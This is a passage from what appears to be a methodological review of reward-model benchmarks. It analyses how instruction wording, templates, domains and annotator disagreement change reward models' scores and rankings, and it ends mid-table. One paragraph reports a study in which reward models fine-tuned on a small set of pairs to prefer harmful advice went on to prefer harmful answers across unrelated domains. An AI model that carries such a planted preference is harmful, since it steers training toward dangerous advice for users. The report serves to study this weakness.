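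The benchmark has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 reworded instructions, or about nine per recording. Three language models checked each rewording, and it was removed if any of them rejected it. In a sample of 210, this filter caught 24 of the 25 rewordings that human annotators thought had changed the meaning. Jeung and colleagues counted scores of 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success, then looked for recordings that received both. The table gives the share of such contradictions for four of the tested models.

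| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Switch between describing the action and the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

Nine wordings are more likely to produce at least one contradiction than a single rewording is to change the verdict. For GPT-5.1, one rewording reversed the original verdict in 4% to 10% of cases. The three columns also use different sets of recordings, which may explain part of the increase from left to right.

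RoboReward-4B is one of two small models trained to score robot recordings, and both were much more stable than most of the general models. This suggests that results from general language models may exaggerate the effect of wording on trained reward models. But the same research group built RoboReward and the benchmark that supplied the recordings, so the specialized models may have been tested on material similar to their training data. They were also more accurate overall, and a model that usually gives the right score has fewer chances to give inconsistent ones.

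### Requests that change which answer is best

Zhou and Li also keep the answers fixed but vary the request. Each of their 1,097 cases has four answers that differ in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. A language model read all four and wrote a separate request to suit each. In a case about the meaning of armed robbery, one request comes from someone preparing legal documents and another from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request has three phrasings.

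The tailored requests test more than rewording because the right answer changes from one request to the next. A reward model that ignored the request and always ranked the four answers in the same order would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases. But it would be right exactly half the time, because each pair of answers appears under two requests, one favoring each answer. The best of the 24 configurations reached 69.97% pairwise accuracy, about 20 points above a fixed ranking.

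Zhou and Li measure consistency separately, as the share of cases in which all three phrasings produce the same ranking of all four answers.

| Model | How it scores | Pairwise accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained to output a score | 69.97% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four answers at once | 69.77% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four answers at once | 67.83% | 10.08% |
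| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of calling the answer good | 66.81% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B | Rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.08% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 52.51% | 42.26% |

The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy but very different consistency. The measure is strict, since a model fails if its third and fourth choices swap under one phrasing, and that swap would not affect best-of-N selection. Even so, the most accurate reward model changed its ranking in about 42% of cases when only the phrasing changed.

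Answer order and ordinary randomness, rather than wording, could explain much of the low consistency among models that rank all four answers at once. Zhou and Li shuffled the answers at random before showing them to these models, and generated text can vary between runs. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the identical prompt. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a ratio for this test, dividing the variance of a judge's scores across versions with the same meaning by the variance across exact repeats. A ratio near 1 would mean that new wording adds little to the noise.

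It also helps to compare rewordings with prompts that ask for something else, because a good reward model's scores should change under those. The protocol in *Poolwise* scores each answer under three rewordings of its prompt, three related prompts with a different task, and four random prompts. If the scores change as much under a rewording as under a new task, the model is probably responding to surface features of the prompt. Small changes under all ten prompts would suggest that the scores depend little on the prompt.

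### A new question around the same items

Ghazaryan and Dönmez ran the experiment that comes closest to changing a template, meaning fixed wording placed around many items. They noticed that their templates didn't resemble the conversations reward models train on, so they rescored part of their data with new templates. Two of the rescored groups come from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. The utilitarianism items compare a more pleasant situation with a less pleasant one, and the commonsense items compare an acceptable action with an unacceptable one.

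| Template | Utilitarianism items | Commonsense items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" | "Is the following action morally acceptable." |
| New | "Describe, in the first person, a situation that a person would find pleasant." | "Describe, in the first person, an action that is morally acceptable." |

In both templates, the reward model scores the situation or action itself as the answer. That is a strange reply to the original template's yes-or-no question, but it is what the user asks for in the new template.

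A second problem was that about half of the commonsense pairs joined unrelated Reddit posts, because Ghazaryan and Dönmez had paired neighboring entries with opposite labels. For the new test, they used only pairs of short items that were nearly identical apart from the morally relevant detail, and scored them under both templates. The results below cover the standard difficulty level and the five models they studied most closely.

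| Reward model | Utilitarianism, original | Utilitarianism, new | Commonsense, original | Commonsense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49.7% | 69.8% | 56.8% | 97.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 58.5% | 73.1% | 54.0% | 95.9% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 41.7% | 69.3% | 39.4% | 99.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 54.4% | 76.8% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 50.6% | 78.7% | 67.5% | 97.4% |

Under the new template, the five models' accuracy on utilitarianism rose from 41.7–58.5% to 69.3–78.7%. On properly paired commonsense items, it rose from 39.4–89.3% to 95.9–99.6%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from about 50 points to less than 4. INF-ORM-70B moved from last place on commonsense to first.

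The gain on utilitarianism ranged from 15 to 28 points, with a standard deviation of 5.6. This implies that a template typically shifts one reward model's score by about 4 points relative to the others, twice the estimate calculated the same way from Wu and colleagues' paraphrases. This estimate is also very rough, since it rests on two templates and five models, but it fits the pattern in studies of language models, where changing the request matters more than rephrasing it.

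The new template helped only slightly on the long Reddit posts. A reward model scored a random acceptable post above a random unacceptable one 55% to 63% of the time before the change and 58% to 66% after it. The posts themselves seem to be hard to score.

### Sign changes and numerical noise

Changing the template can reverse the conclusion of a bias test. StereoSet, a dataset of stereotypes about race, gender, profession and religion, pairs a short context with several possible next sentences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first presented the context alone, then added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence. They report log-odds, which are positive if a reward model prefers the sentence that contradicts the stereotype and negative if it prefers the stereotypical one.

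Adding the instruction moved InternLM2-7B from 0.373 to −0.220 and cut how often it preferred the sentence against the stereotype from 59% to 45%. ArmoRM-8B moved the other way, from −0.173 to 0.025, or from 46% to 51%. The other three models moved by 0.10 or less. These average changes are small, but the instruction changed 13% to 23% of individual decisions, depending on the model.

The largest change came in a comparison between a stereotypical sentence and one unrelated to the context. Without the instruction, InternLM2-7B chose the unrelated sentence 56% of the time, which made it seem to avoid stereotypes at the expense of relevance. With the instruction, it chose that sentence 13% of the time and behaved like the other four models. Within the gender, profession and race categories, scores for stereotypical sentences against their opposites kept their direction wherever they differed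 from zero, so the findings for those categories are more reliable than the overall average.

On WinoGender, the dataset of paired pronouns, adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9% to 32% of decisions. Skywork-8B scored the female version above the male one 27% of the time without the instruction and 39% with it. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez also rescored identical inputs with a different batch size, the number of inputs processed together. Although this should make no difference, it changed 2% to 20% of decisions on WinoGender and 0.2% to 4.3% on StereoSet. Small rounding differences can reverse a decision when a reward model gives two sentences almost the same score.

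Even a reward model that outputs a number is therefore not perfectly repeatable. The noise matters little when one answer is clearly better, but it can account for part of an apparent template effect when the answers differ only in a pronoun. Rescoring the items under the original template would show how large that part is, and it takes no more work than scoring one extra template.

### The instruction given to a judge

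Switching between Frick and colleagues' two instructions for judges changed accuracy by 7 to 9 points. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) examined what kind of errors such a change produces. Its benchmark has 272 recordings of AI agents using ordinary software, which people labeled as successes or failures. Six general or specialized vision-language models judged the recordings under two instructions from earlier projects. The first requires a description of each screenshot and then an overall verdict. The second also requires the model to identify redundant steps and the first error, and to suggest corrections.

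The second instruction made most of the judges stricter. GLM-4.5V accepted 93% of the successful recordings under the first instruction and 77% under the second, while the share of failed recordings it correctly rejected rose from 71% to 84%. Its success verdicts became more reliable, going from 77% to 83% correct, but its failure verdicts fell from 90% to 78% correct. Its overall accuracy fell from 82% to 80%. Across the six models, overall accuracy changed by between -2.5 and +5.5 points, and with 272 recordings much of that could be chance.

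Strictness matters when a judge gives verdicts one at a time, for example to decide which recordings to keep as training data. It matters less for pairwise accuracy, because an instruction that lowers both answers' scores equally doesn't change their order. The results in *CUARewardBench* therefore show an effect on absolute judgments but only weakly suggest an effect on rankings.

The team also combined two judges' verdicts under the stricter instruction with a third verdict under the more lenient one, and accepted a result only if all three agreed. Verdicts of success were then right 90% of the time and verdicts of failure 93%, but about a third of the recordings got no verdict. The team has not tested whether training on the remaining two-thirds gives better agents.

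### Invalid test or unlucky draw

Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the near-chance results on utilitarianism and commonsense came from the format, and that nobody should read differences between models on those items as differences in ethical judgment. On this view, the original template was a mistake. People who ask a yes-or-no question don't want a story in reply, so the template doesn't represent the prompts that researchers want to generalize to. Treating it as a random draw from those prompts would inflate the estimated variation between templates with an avoidable error. The remedy would be to use one good template instead of twenty mediocre ones. The commonsense results support this view, since the five models hardly differed once the question made sense.

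But the mistake was hard to see in advance, because the justice items in the same study also followed a constant yes-or-no question, and the five models got 84% to 91% of them right. If researchers call a template invalid only after seeing a low score, they will keep the templates that suit reward models and overestimate accuracy. A higher score also doesn't prove that the new template is right, since a third template might raise accuracy on utilitarianism to 90% or lower it again.

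The choice between the two readings can change which reward model looks better. On utilitarianism, ArmoRM-8B leads Eurus-RM-7B by 7.9 points under the original template and trails it by 5.6 under the new one. With 4,807 items, the standard error from the choice of items is only about 1 point, so either result alone would look conclusive. If the original template is invalid, Eurus-RM-7B is ahead. If both templates are draws from a larger set, ArmoRM-8B leads by 1.2 points on average, but the 95% interval is roughly 86 points either way because two templates with such different results provide almost no information about the average over all templates.

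Part of the disagreement goes away if the tester checks validity before any reward model scores the items, so that the check doesn't depend on how the models perform. People who don't know the labels could read the prompt with both answers and choose the better reply. If they can't recover the intended label under some template, the tester drops it and treats the remaining templates as a sample. This check would probably have exposed the yes-or-no question.

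It would not have exposed the boxed answers in RewardBench. Anyone who knows some geometry can see that 76° is right and 90° is wrong, so each item is valid by itself, and the flaw appears only across the whole set. Finding it takes a different check, such as testing whether always choosing the boxed or the longer answer, regardless of content, predicts the labels.

The intended use also affects which templates are valid. Someone training a chatbot cares about the prompts its users will write, which have little to do with the original ETHICS template. Someone using a reward model to sort existing statements into acceptable and unacceptable ones might well put the same question before each statement. For that person, the near-chance accuracy under the original template is a real result and a good reason to try another question before relying on the scores.

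## Comparisons across domains

Leaderboards rank reward models by their average score over a few domains, four in the original RewardBench and six in RewardBench 2. If the claim is only that model A has a higher average than model B on RewardBench 2's six domains, the domains are a fixed facet and the only sampling error comes from the choice of items. People who call A "the better reward model" usually also expect it to win in domains the benchmark leaves out, such as translation or legal advice. That claim treats the six domains as a sample, so its error also includes the interaction between reward model and domain.

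### The top five models on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues publish scores by domain. These are the five models with the highest averages.

| Reward model | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen-72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
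| LMUnit-Llama-70B | 84.6 | 48.8 | 71.6 | 90.7 | 97.0 | 90.6 | 80.6 |
| PGRM | 79.4 | 50.6 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

Four of the five models come first in at least one domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest average but leads in math by 12 points. The Skywork model leads overall, but its margin over LMUnit-Qwen-72B would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.1 without the instruction-following domain.

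The method of mean squares can separate general differences between models from the interaction:

1. The overall mean is 81.25, and the five averages deviate from it by 2.88, 0.83, −0.70, −1.25 and −1.77. The squares of these deviations sum to 14.18. Multiplying by 6 domains and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of models) gives a mean square for models of 21.3.
2. The interaction in each cell is the score minus the model's average minus the domain's average plus the overall mean. For Gemini in math, it is 89.8 − 79.5 − 77.1 + 81.25, or about 14.4. The 30 squared values sum to 798, and dividing by 20 (4 × 5) gives a mean square of 39.9.
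3. The variance component for models is (21.3 − 39.9) / 6 = −3.1, which counts as zero.

The five averages are therefore no further apart than the interaction alone would produce. Skywork's lead of 4.7 points over Gemini is clear only for these six domains. If we treat the domains as fixed, the standard error of the difference between two averages is at most about 1.5 points, and the lead is 3 standard errors. If we treat them as a random sample from a wider set, the standard error is √(2 × 39.9 / 6), or 3.6 points, and the lead is only 1.3 standard errors.

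The interaction term also includes sampling error, because each domain has only 102 to 495 prompts. That error would account for at most about 7 of the 39.9, so a typical interaction is still close to 6 points.

The estimate of zero is less certain because these are the top five of more than 100 models, and choosing models for their high averages makes those averages similar. Across all 21 models in the published table, the mean squares are 58.0 for models and 34.2 for the interaction. This gives a standard deviation of about 2 points in the models' general accuracies and a generalizability coefficient of 0.41 for six domains. Gemini accounts for more than half of the interaction among the top five, and without it the estimate for the other four is 0.5. The five models may well differ in general accuracy, but by too little to detect with six domains.

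Malik and colleagues also chose the domains deliberately, adding factuality, precise instructions and Ties because existing benchmarks did not capture those abilities. The calculation applies to new domains only if they differ from one another about as much as these six do.

### Same task, different subjects

The domains in RewardBench 2 differ in task as well as subject. For example, the reward model has to spot a wrong result in Math, but give the right answers similar scores in Ties. Zhou and Li used the same task in all four of their domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety), which was to find the answer whose style suits the request.

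The ranking of reward models barely changes across domains when the task stays the same. Zhou and Li report pairwise accuracy by domain for five models trained to output a score, and only the models in second and third place ever swap. The mean squares are 32.9 for models and 0.75 for the interaction between model and domain, which gives a coefficient of 0.98. This is the best evidence in this report that a ranking can carry over to new subjects, and it suggests that much of the interaction in RewardBench 2 comes from the tasks. But the same process produced the data for all four domains, and Zhou and Li selected these five models as representative of a larger group.

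The ranking is less stable between different types of reward model. A general language model that scores an answer by how likely the model is to call it good almost matches the best trained model on reasoning (65.7% compared with 65.9%) but trails it by 5 points on writing. Zhou and Li suspect that the long answers in the writing domain, which average 1,454 tokens, distract language models from the requested style.

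### Safety, moral norms and ethics

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models on social judgments that standard benchmarks hardly cover. The safety items pair a safe response with an unsafe one. The items on moral norms describe a situation and an intention, followed by an action that either respects or breaks an unstated social norm. The ethics items come from ETHICS and include the subsets whose scores depended heavily on the template. The table shows accuracy for the five models they studied most closely.

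| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

A different model ranks first in each of the three domains. Eurus-RM-7B is first on moral norms and last on safety, while InternLM2-7B is first on ethics and last on moral norms. INF-ORM-70B has the highest RewardBench score but ranks first in none of the three. The estimated variance component for models is again negative because the mean square for models (2.7) is smaller than the mean square for the interaction (9.3).

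The result is very different for all 27 models, whose accuracies on these domains range from 30% to 95%. Their general accuracies have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the coefficient for three domains is 0.79. Social accuracy carries over well enough to separate weak models from strong ones, but not to rank the strong ones. Large exceptions occur even near the top. For example, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scores 94.0% on RewardBench but only 64.9% on moral norms, 26 points below the company's 8-billion-parameter model.

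Ghazaryan and Dönmez also compared RewardBench scores with their own measures for the 24 models that had both. RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy over the three domains and −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. The negative correlation is weak evidence that better reward models are more sexist, because its p-value is 0.07 and 11 of the 24 models are policy models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The DPO models' scores come from the probabilities they assign to answers, and most of these models show little preference either way on gender. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation is +0.18, which is also indistinguishable from zero.

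The 0.80 correlation needs a similar correction. It falls to 0.48 (p = 0.10) among the 13 dedicated reward models, so part of it reflects the gap between the two types of model. Among the same 13 models, the correlations for stereotypes about race and religion rise from 0.56 and 0.52 to about 0.7. But in the full set of 24 models, these associations disappear when models are compared only with others built on the same base model. A RewardBench score may therefore reflect the choice of base model more than how well the training method deals with stereotypes.

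### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Some of this drop may be due to unfamiliar prompts, since most of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are new. However, the new benchmark also has harder items, different domains and four answers per prompt, which could also lower scores.

The number of answers could account for much of the drop. A reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the preferred answer above three rejected ones 73% of the time (0.9³) if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because a high score for the preferred answer helps in every comparison, and the figure is about 78% if the scores follow a normal distribution. A reward model could therefore lose 12 to 17 points on equally hard items just because there are more rejected answers. Zhou and Li scored the same items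 both ways, and the 11 configurations in their main tables lost 21 to 25 points, though they started from much lower pairwise accuracies.

Scores by domain show where the models lost points. Malik and colleagues designed Focus, Safety and Math as improved versions of parts of earlier benchmarks, so they roughly correspond to the original benchmark's Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning categories. The older scores below come from *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) for the smaller model and *Skywork-Reward* (2024) for the larger one.

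| RewardBench category → RewardBench 2 domain | Skywork-8B, first version | Skywork-27B, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard → Focus | 87.3 → 96.2 | 91.4 → 93.2 |
| Safety → Safety | 90.8 → 93.3 | 92.0 → 94.2 |
| Reasoning → Math | 96.2 → 62.8 | 96.1 → 70.5 |
| No counterpart → Factuality | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| No counterpart → Precise instructions | 42.5 | 40.3 |
| No counterpart → Ties | 74.1 | 82.6 |

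Both models scored higher on Focus and Safety, even though the preferred answer had to outscore more alternatives. Their averages fell because of Math and the three domains with no counterpart in the old test. Focus and Math both use new prompts from real users, but their scores moved in opposite directions, so new prompts alone can't explain the overall drop. The boxed answers also inflated the old reasoning scores by an unknown amount.

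Whether models keep their order is a better test of generalization than how far their scores fall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both versions for 34 models. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.88, which is high but below the 0.97 among the 17 models that Malik and colleagues trained. Scores drop by 23 points on average, with individual drops ranging from 11 to 43. ArmoRM-8B and InternLM2-20B, for example, are almost tied on the original, at 90.4 and 90.2, but 10 points apart on the new version, at 66.5 and 56.3.

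Two of Liu, Zeng and colleagues' own models have the smallest drops, and one of them leads the table of the top five. These models may really be better, but leakage or tuning to the benchmark could also have helped them. *Skywork-Reward* similarly acknowledged that the first generation's high RewardBench scores might reflect overfitting.

Other benchmarks agree less with the original RewardBench among high-scoring models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve results elsewhere. QRM-Gemma-27B beats RM-Mistral-7B on RewardBench by 94.4 to 80.9, but its average over the other six benchmarks is about 2 points lower. The 20 highest-ranked models on RewardBench also provide less evidence than 20 independent models would, because 16 of them share a base model, directly or indirectly, or have very similar training data.

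### Which training data is better depends on the domain

Developers build reward models in many different ways, which makes it hard to tell why two models' results differ. Malik and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, training reward models from the same base models on two datasets: Tulu, with about 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and Skywork, with 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets.

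The Skywork data gave better six-domain averages with all five base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, by 0.8 to 4 points. However, the lead varies greatly by domain.

| Domain | Average lead of the Skywork data over the Tulu data, in points |
|---|---|
| Factuality | −10.9 |
| Precise instructions | +1.0 |
| Math | −0.2 |
| Safety | +6.8 |
| Focus | +15.3 |
| Ties | +2.3 |
| Average | +2.4 |

Without Focus, the two datasets would be nearly tied. If the six domains are treated as a sample of possible domains, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −7 to 11 points, so the results don't show which dataset would be better across other domains. Each score also comes from the best training run for its combination, which makes the scores somewhat too high.

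The differences between domains are still useful to a developer with a particular purpose. With every base model, training on the Tulu data gave higher factuality scores than training on the Skywork data, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while the Skywork data gave higher scores on safety and Focus. Training on both datasets gave the highest average with all five base models. In math, the base model mattered more than the training data. A reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a model family strong in mathematics, scored 71.6, while the best 70-billion-parameter reward model in this experiment scored 69.9.

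### Newer domains and other languages

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long research reports. Trained models that do well on both versions of RewardBench do poorly there, and general language models acting as judges do better. Models of the same type differed only slightly on these reports. Zhou and Li found that trained models did better than judges at matching styles. Which type of reward model does better therefore also depends on the domain.

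The ranking of two reward models can also reverse when the test measures personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user in three areas: art and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. InternLM2-20B scores 3 to 8 points below the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 model in all three, although it scores higher on both versions of RewardBench. Rankings of ordinary language models can also change between domains. In *CoEval* (2026), the model with the best pooled result over four domains was the right choice in only one of them.

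In comparisons across languages, it matters whether a benchmark translates old items or uses new ones. *mR3* (2025) reports results for a 49-billion-parameter multilingual model from Nvidia. The model scores 89.6% on RewardBench and 89.0% on a version translated into other languages, but 76.3% on MM-Eval, a separate multilingual benchmark, and 68.4% on IndoPref, which contains Indonesian preferences. Translation alone lowered the score by only 0.6 points. The larger drops can't be attributed to language, because the prompts, answers and labels also changed.

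Other models may lose more. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models did better on cultural questions in English and Chinese than in Thai and Vietnamese, and that performance also differed across four cultural domains. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) uses professional human translations of RewardBench items, so the content is the same in all 23 languages. As its title indicates, it is about evaluators that give higher scores in languages with less training data. Higher scores of this kind, like a change in a judge's strictness, matter more for fixed thresholds than for pairwise accuracy.

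Some learned preferences spread widely across domains. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs from one domain to prefer harmful advice. The model trained on medical advice then preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from seven other domains, and the one trained on financial advice did so in 95%. All the test answers came from Claude, so the harmful ones may share a style that is easy to recognize in any domain. The preference also spread unevenly, with the medical model choosing the harmful answer in every pair about home repairs but in only 55% of those about relationships.

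## Annotators and judges as a source of variation

The label on a preference pair also depends on who gives it. Annotators can disagree because of lasting differences in taste, for example if one always likes short answers and another always likes long ones. The same annotator can also choose differently on another day. Some pairs have no single correct label, because the two replies are equally good or the prompt is ambiguous.

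When a large group splits evenly between answers A and B, the variance may lie entirely between people, with each person always choosing the same answer, or entirely within people, with everyone choosing A half the time. One label per person gives the same result in both cases, so only asking the same people again can distinguish them. An item with no determinate answer can produce either pattern, since people may settle on different readings of an ambiguous prompt or pick at random between equally good replies. The split then tends to recur with new annotators.

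The annotator can replace the template in the variance model. A reward model scores 1 if it ranks the annotator's preferred answer first, and 0 otherwise. Lasting differences between annotators enter mainly through the interaction between reward model and annotator, var(pa), because a reward model that favors short answers does better with annotators who like them. Like var(pt) for templates, var(pa) can change how reward models rank, and its effect shrinks only with more annotators.

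Annotator inconsistency adds to the residual, which shrinks with more labels of any kind. It also pulls every reward model's measured accuracy toward 50%. If annotators reverse a fifth of their labels at random, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A model with a true accuracy of 76% scores 65.6%, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4.

Items that split annotators evenly also shrink the lead, because any choice matches about half of all annotators. But a benchmark normally fixes one label per item, so a reward model can score higher on these items if its choices match the tastes of the particular people who labeled them.

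### Why annotators disagree on preference pairs

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both answers in each of 12,000 pairs. Setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

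The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and sorted them by cause. One pair can have several causes, and the table gives the main ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
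| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In one case, annotators disagreed over a 356-word and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. The causes they found make this plausible, but reading the pairs of answers can't show whether annotators would make the same choices a week later.

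Some of these causes also depend on the template. A template that asks for one sentence would leave annotators little room to disagree about length, so its results may understate how much people differ on open-ended questions.

### What a majority label hides

Developers usually reduce several votes to the majority choice, so a 3–2 vote gets the same label as a 5–0 vote. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a panel of five picks A about 68% of the time, and two such panels give the same label only 57% of the time. Researchers can't tell from the label alone whether the minority had different tastes, chose carelessly or saw two equally good answers.

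Reward models trained on these labels tend to pick a clear winner even when annotators are split. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the combined HelpSteer2 ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses in a pair was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, train on the share of votes for each answer instead. This keeps more information, but the Bradley–Terry formula can express a 60–40 split only as a small difference in scores. It therefore treats two nearly equal answers like two answers that divide people sharply. Their alternative gives each answer an average score *r* and a standard deviation *s*:

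P(A preferred to B) = Φ((*r*_A − *r*_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 2 and 1 and standard deviations of 1, the probability is 76%. Multiplying all four numbers by ten leaves it at 76%, so choices between pairs can't determine how large the spread is. Fang and colleagues prove that two more labels per answer, recording whether it meets a low threshold and a high one, are enough to determine it. In their experiments, those labels came from other reward models or from judges, so the estimated spread depends partly on automated judgments.

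### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data have the same problem. It uses two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. Neither analysis uses pairwise choices.

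When one person rated two similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Some of these differences are legitimate, because the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. But one annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 17% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. One annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

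Most items appear only once per annotator, so Ghafouri and colleagues also measure whether a person's ratings are consistent within a theme:

1. Three language models assign the prompts to 36 harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers keep only the assignments on which all three agree.
2. For each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculate the variance of the ratings.
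3. They repeatedly draw the same number of prompts at random from everything that annotator rated, and average the variances of these draws. This is the variance expected under random grouping.
4. They divide the variance within the theme by the expected variance.

In an invented example, a person rates six privacy prompts 90, 60, 75, 40, 85 and 70, which gives a variance of 330. If random sets of six ratings from the same person have an average variance of 660, the inconsistency ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Comparing each person's ratings with their own corrects for differences in how much of the scale people use.

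The ratios were mostly below 1 (t = −15.29), so the typical annotator's ratings follow some pattern within themes. Age, politics and other traits predicted the ratio poorly. In a mixed-effects model that included these traits, themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance (0.036) and annotators for about a ninth (0.008), with a residual of 0.026. A few careless annotators are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the inconsistency.

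The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with a person's average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix instead gives counts from simulated panels of five, in which 17 prompts changed verdict with only the more consistent annotators and 11 with only the less consistent ones.

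The ratio is an imperfect measure of inconsistency because a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and an annotator who carefully separates them will have a high variance for a good reason. The link with leniency could also come from the scale, since a strict annotator who rates nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 has little room to vary within a harmful theme. The repeated and reworded items are therefore better evidence that people contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether removing inconsistent annotators produces better reward models is still an open question.

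Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will look reliable. Their disagreement counts as a lasting difference, though clearer instructions might remove it.

### A right answer for one user

In *Personalized RewardBench*, the label depends on the user by design. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of things one user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the preferred answer to follow the list and the rejected answer to avoid it. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes. The preferred answers averaged at least 4.8 on every measure.

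The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the user's preferred answer in 72.4% of pairs on art and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. But the main test withheld the user's history, so models had no information about whose preferences applied. Models scored almost perfectly when they received the user's actual list of preferences. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy. When another model first inferred a list from that history, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score.

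The 76% ceiling therefore comes largely from missing information. These questions have a correct answer for a given user, but a reward model that sees only the question and the answers can only predict what most people would want. Even the above-chance scores may have little to do with personal taste. The rejected answers were 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful on average, so a model could reject them without knowing the user. Gemini-3-Flash was also judging answers it had written.

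The benchmark has only one user per question, so we can't use it to estimate how often two users would want opposite answers. That would require a crossed design, in which several users say what they want for the same pair.

### More items or more raters

A tester with a fixed budget can buy labels for more items or more labels per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree*, using a simulator fitted to five sets of human ratings. One simulated model answers just as the human raters do, and the other has random noise added. For one of the noise levels they tried, the table gives the smallest budget that detected the difference between the models at the 5% significance level and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

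| Ratings of | Matching the majority vote: total ratings | Raters per item | Matching the full spread of votes: total ratings | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
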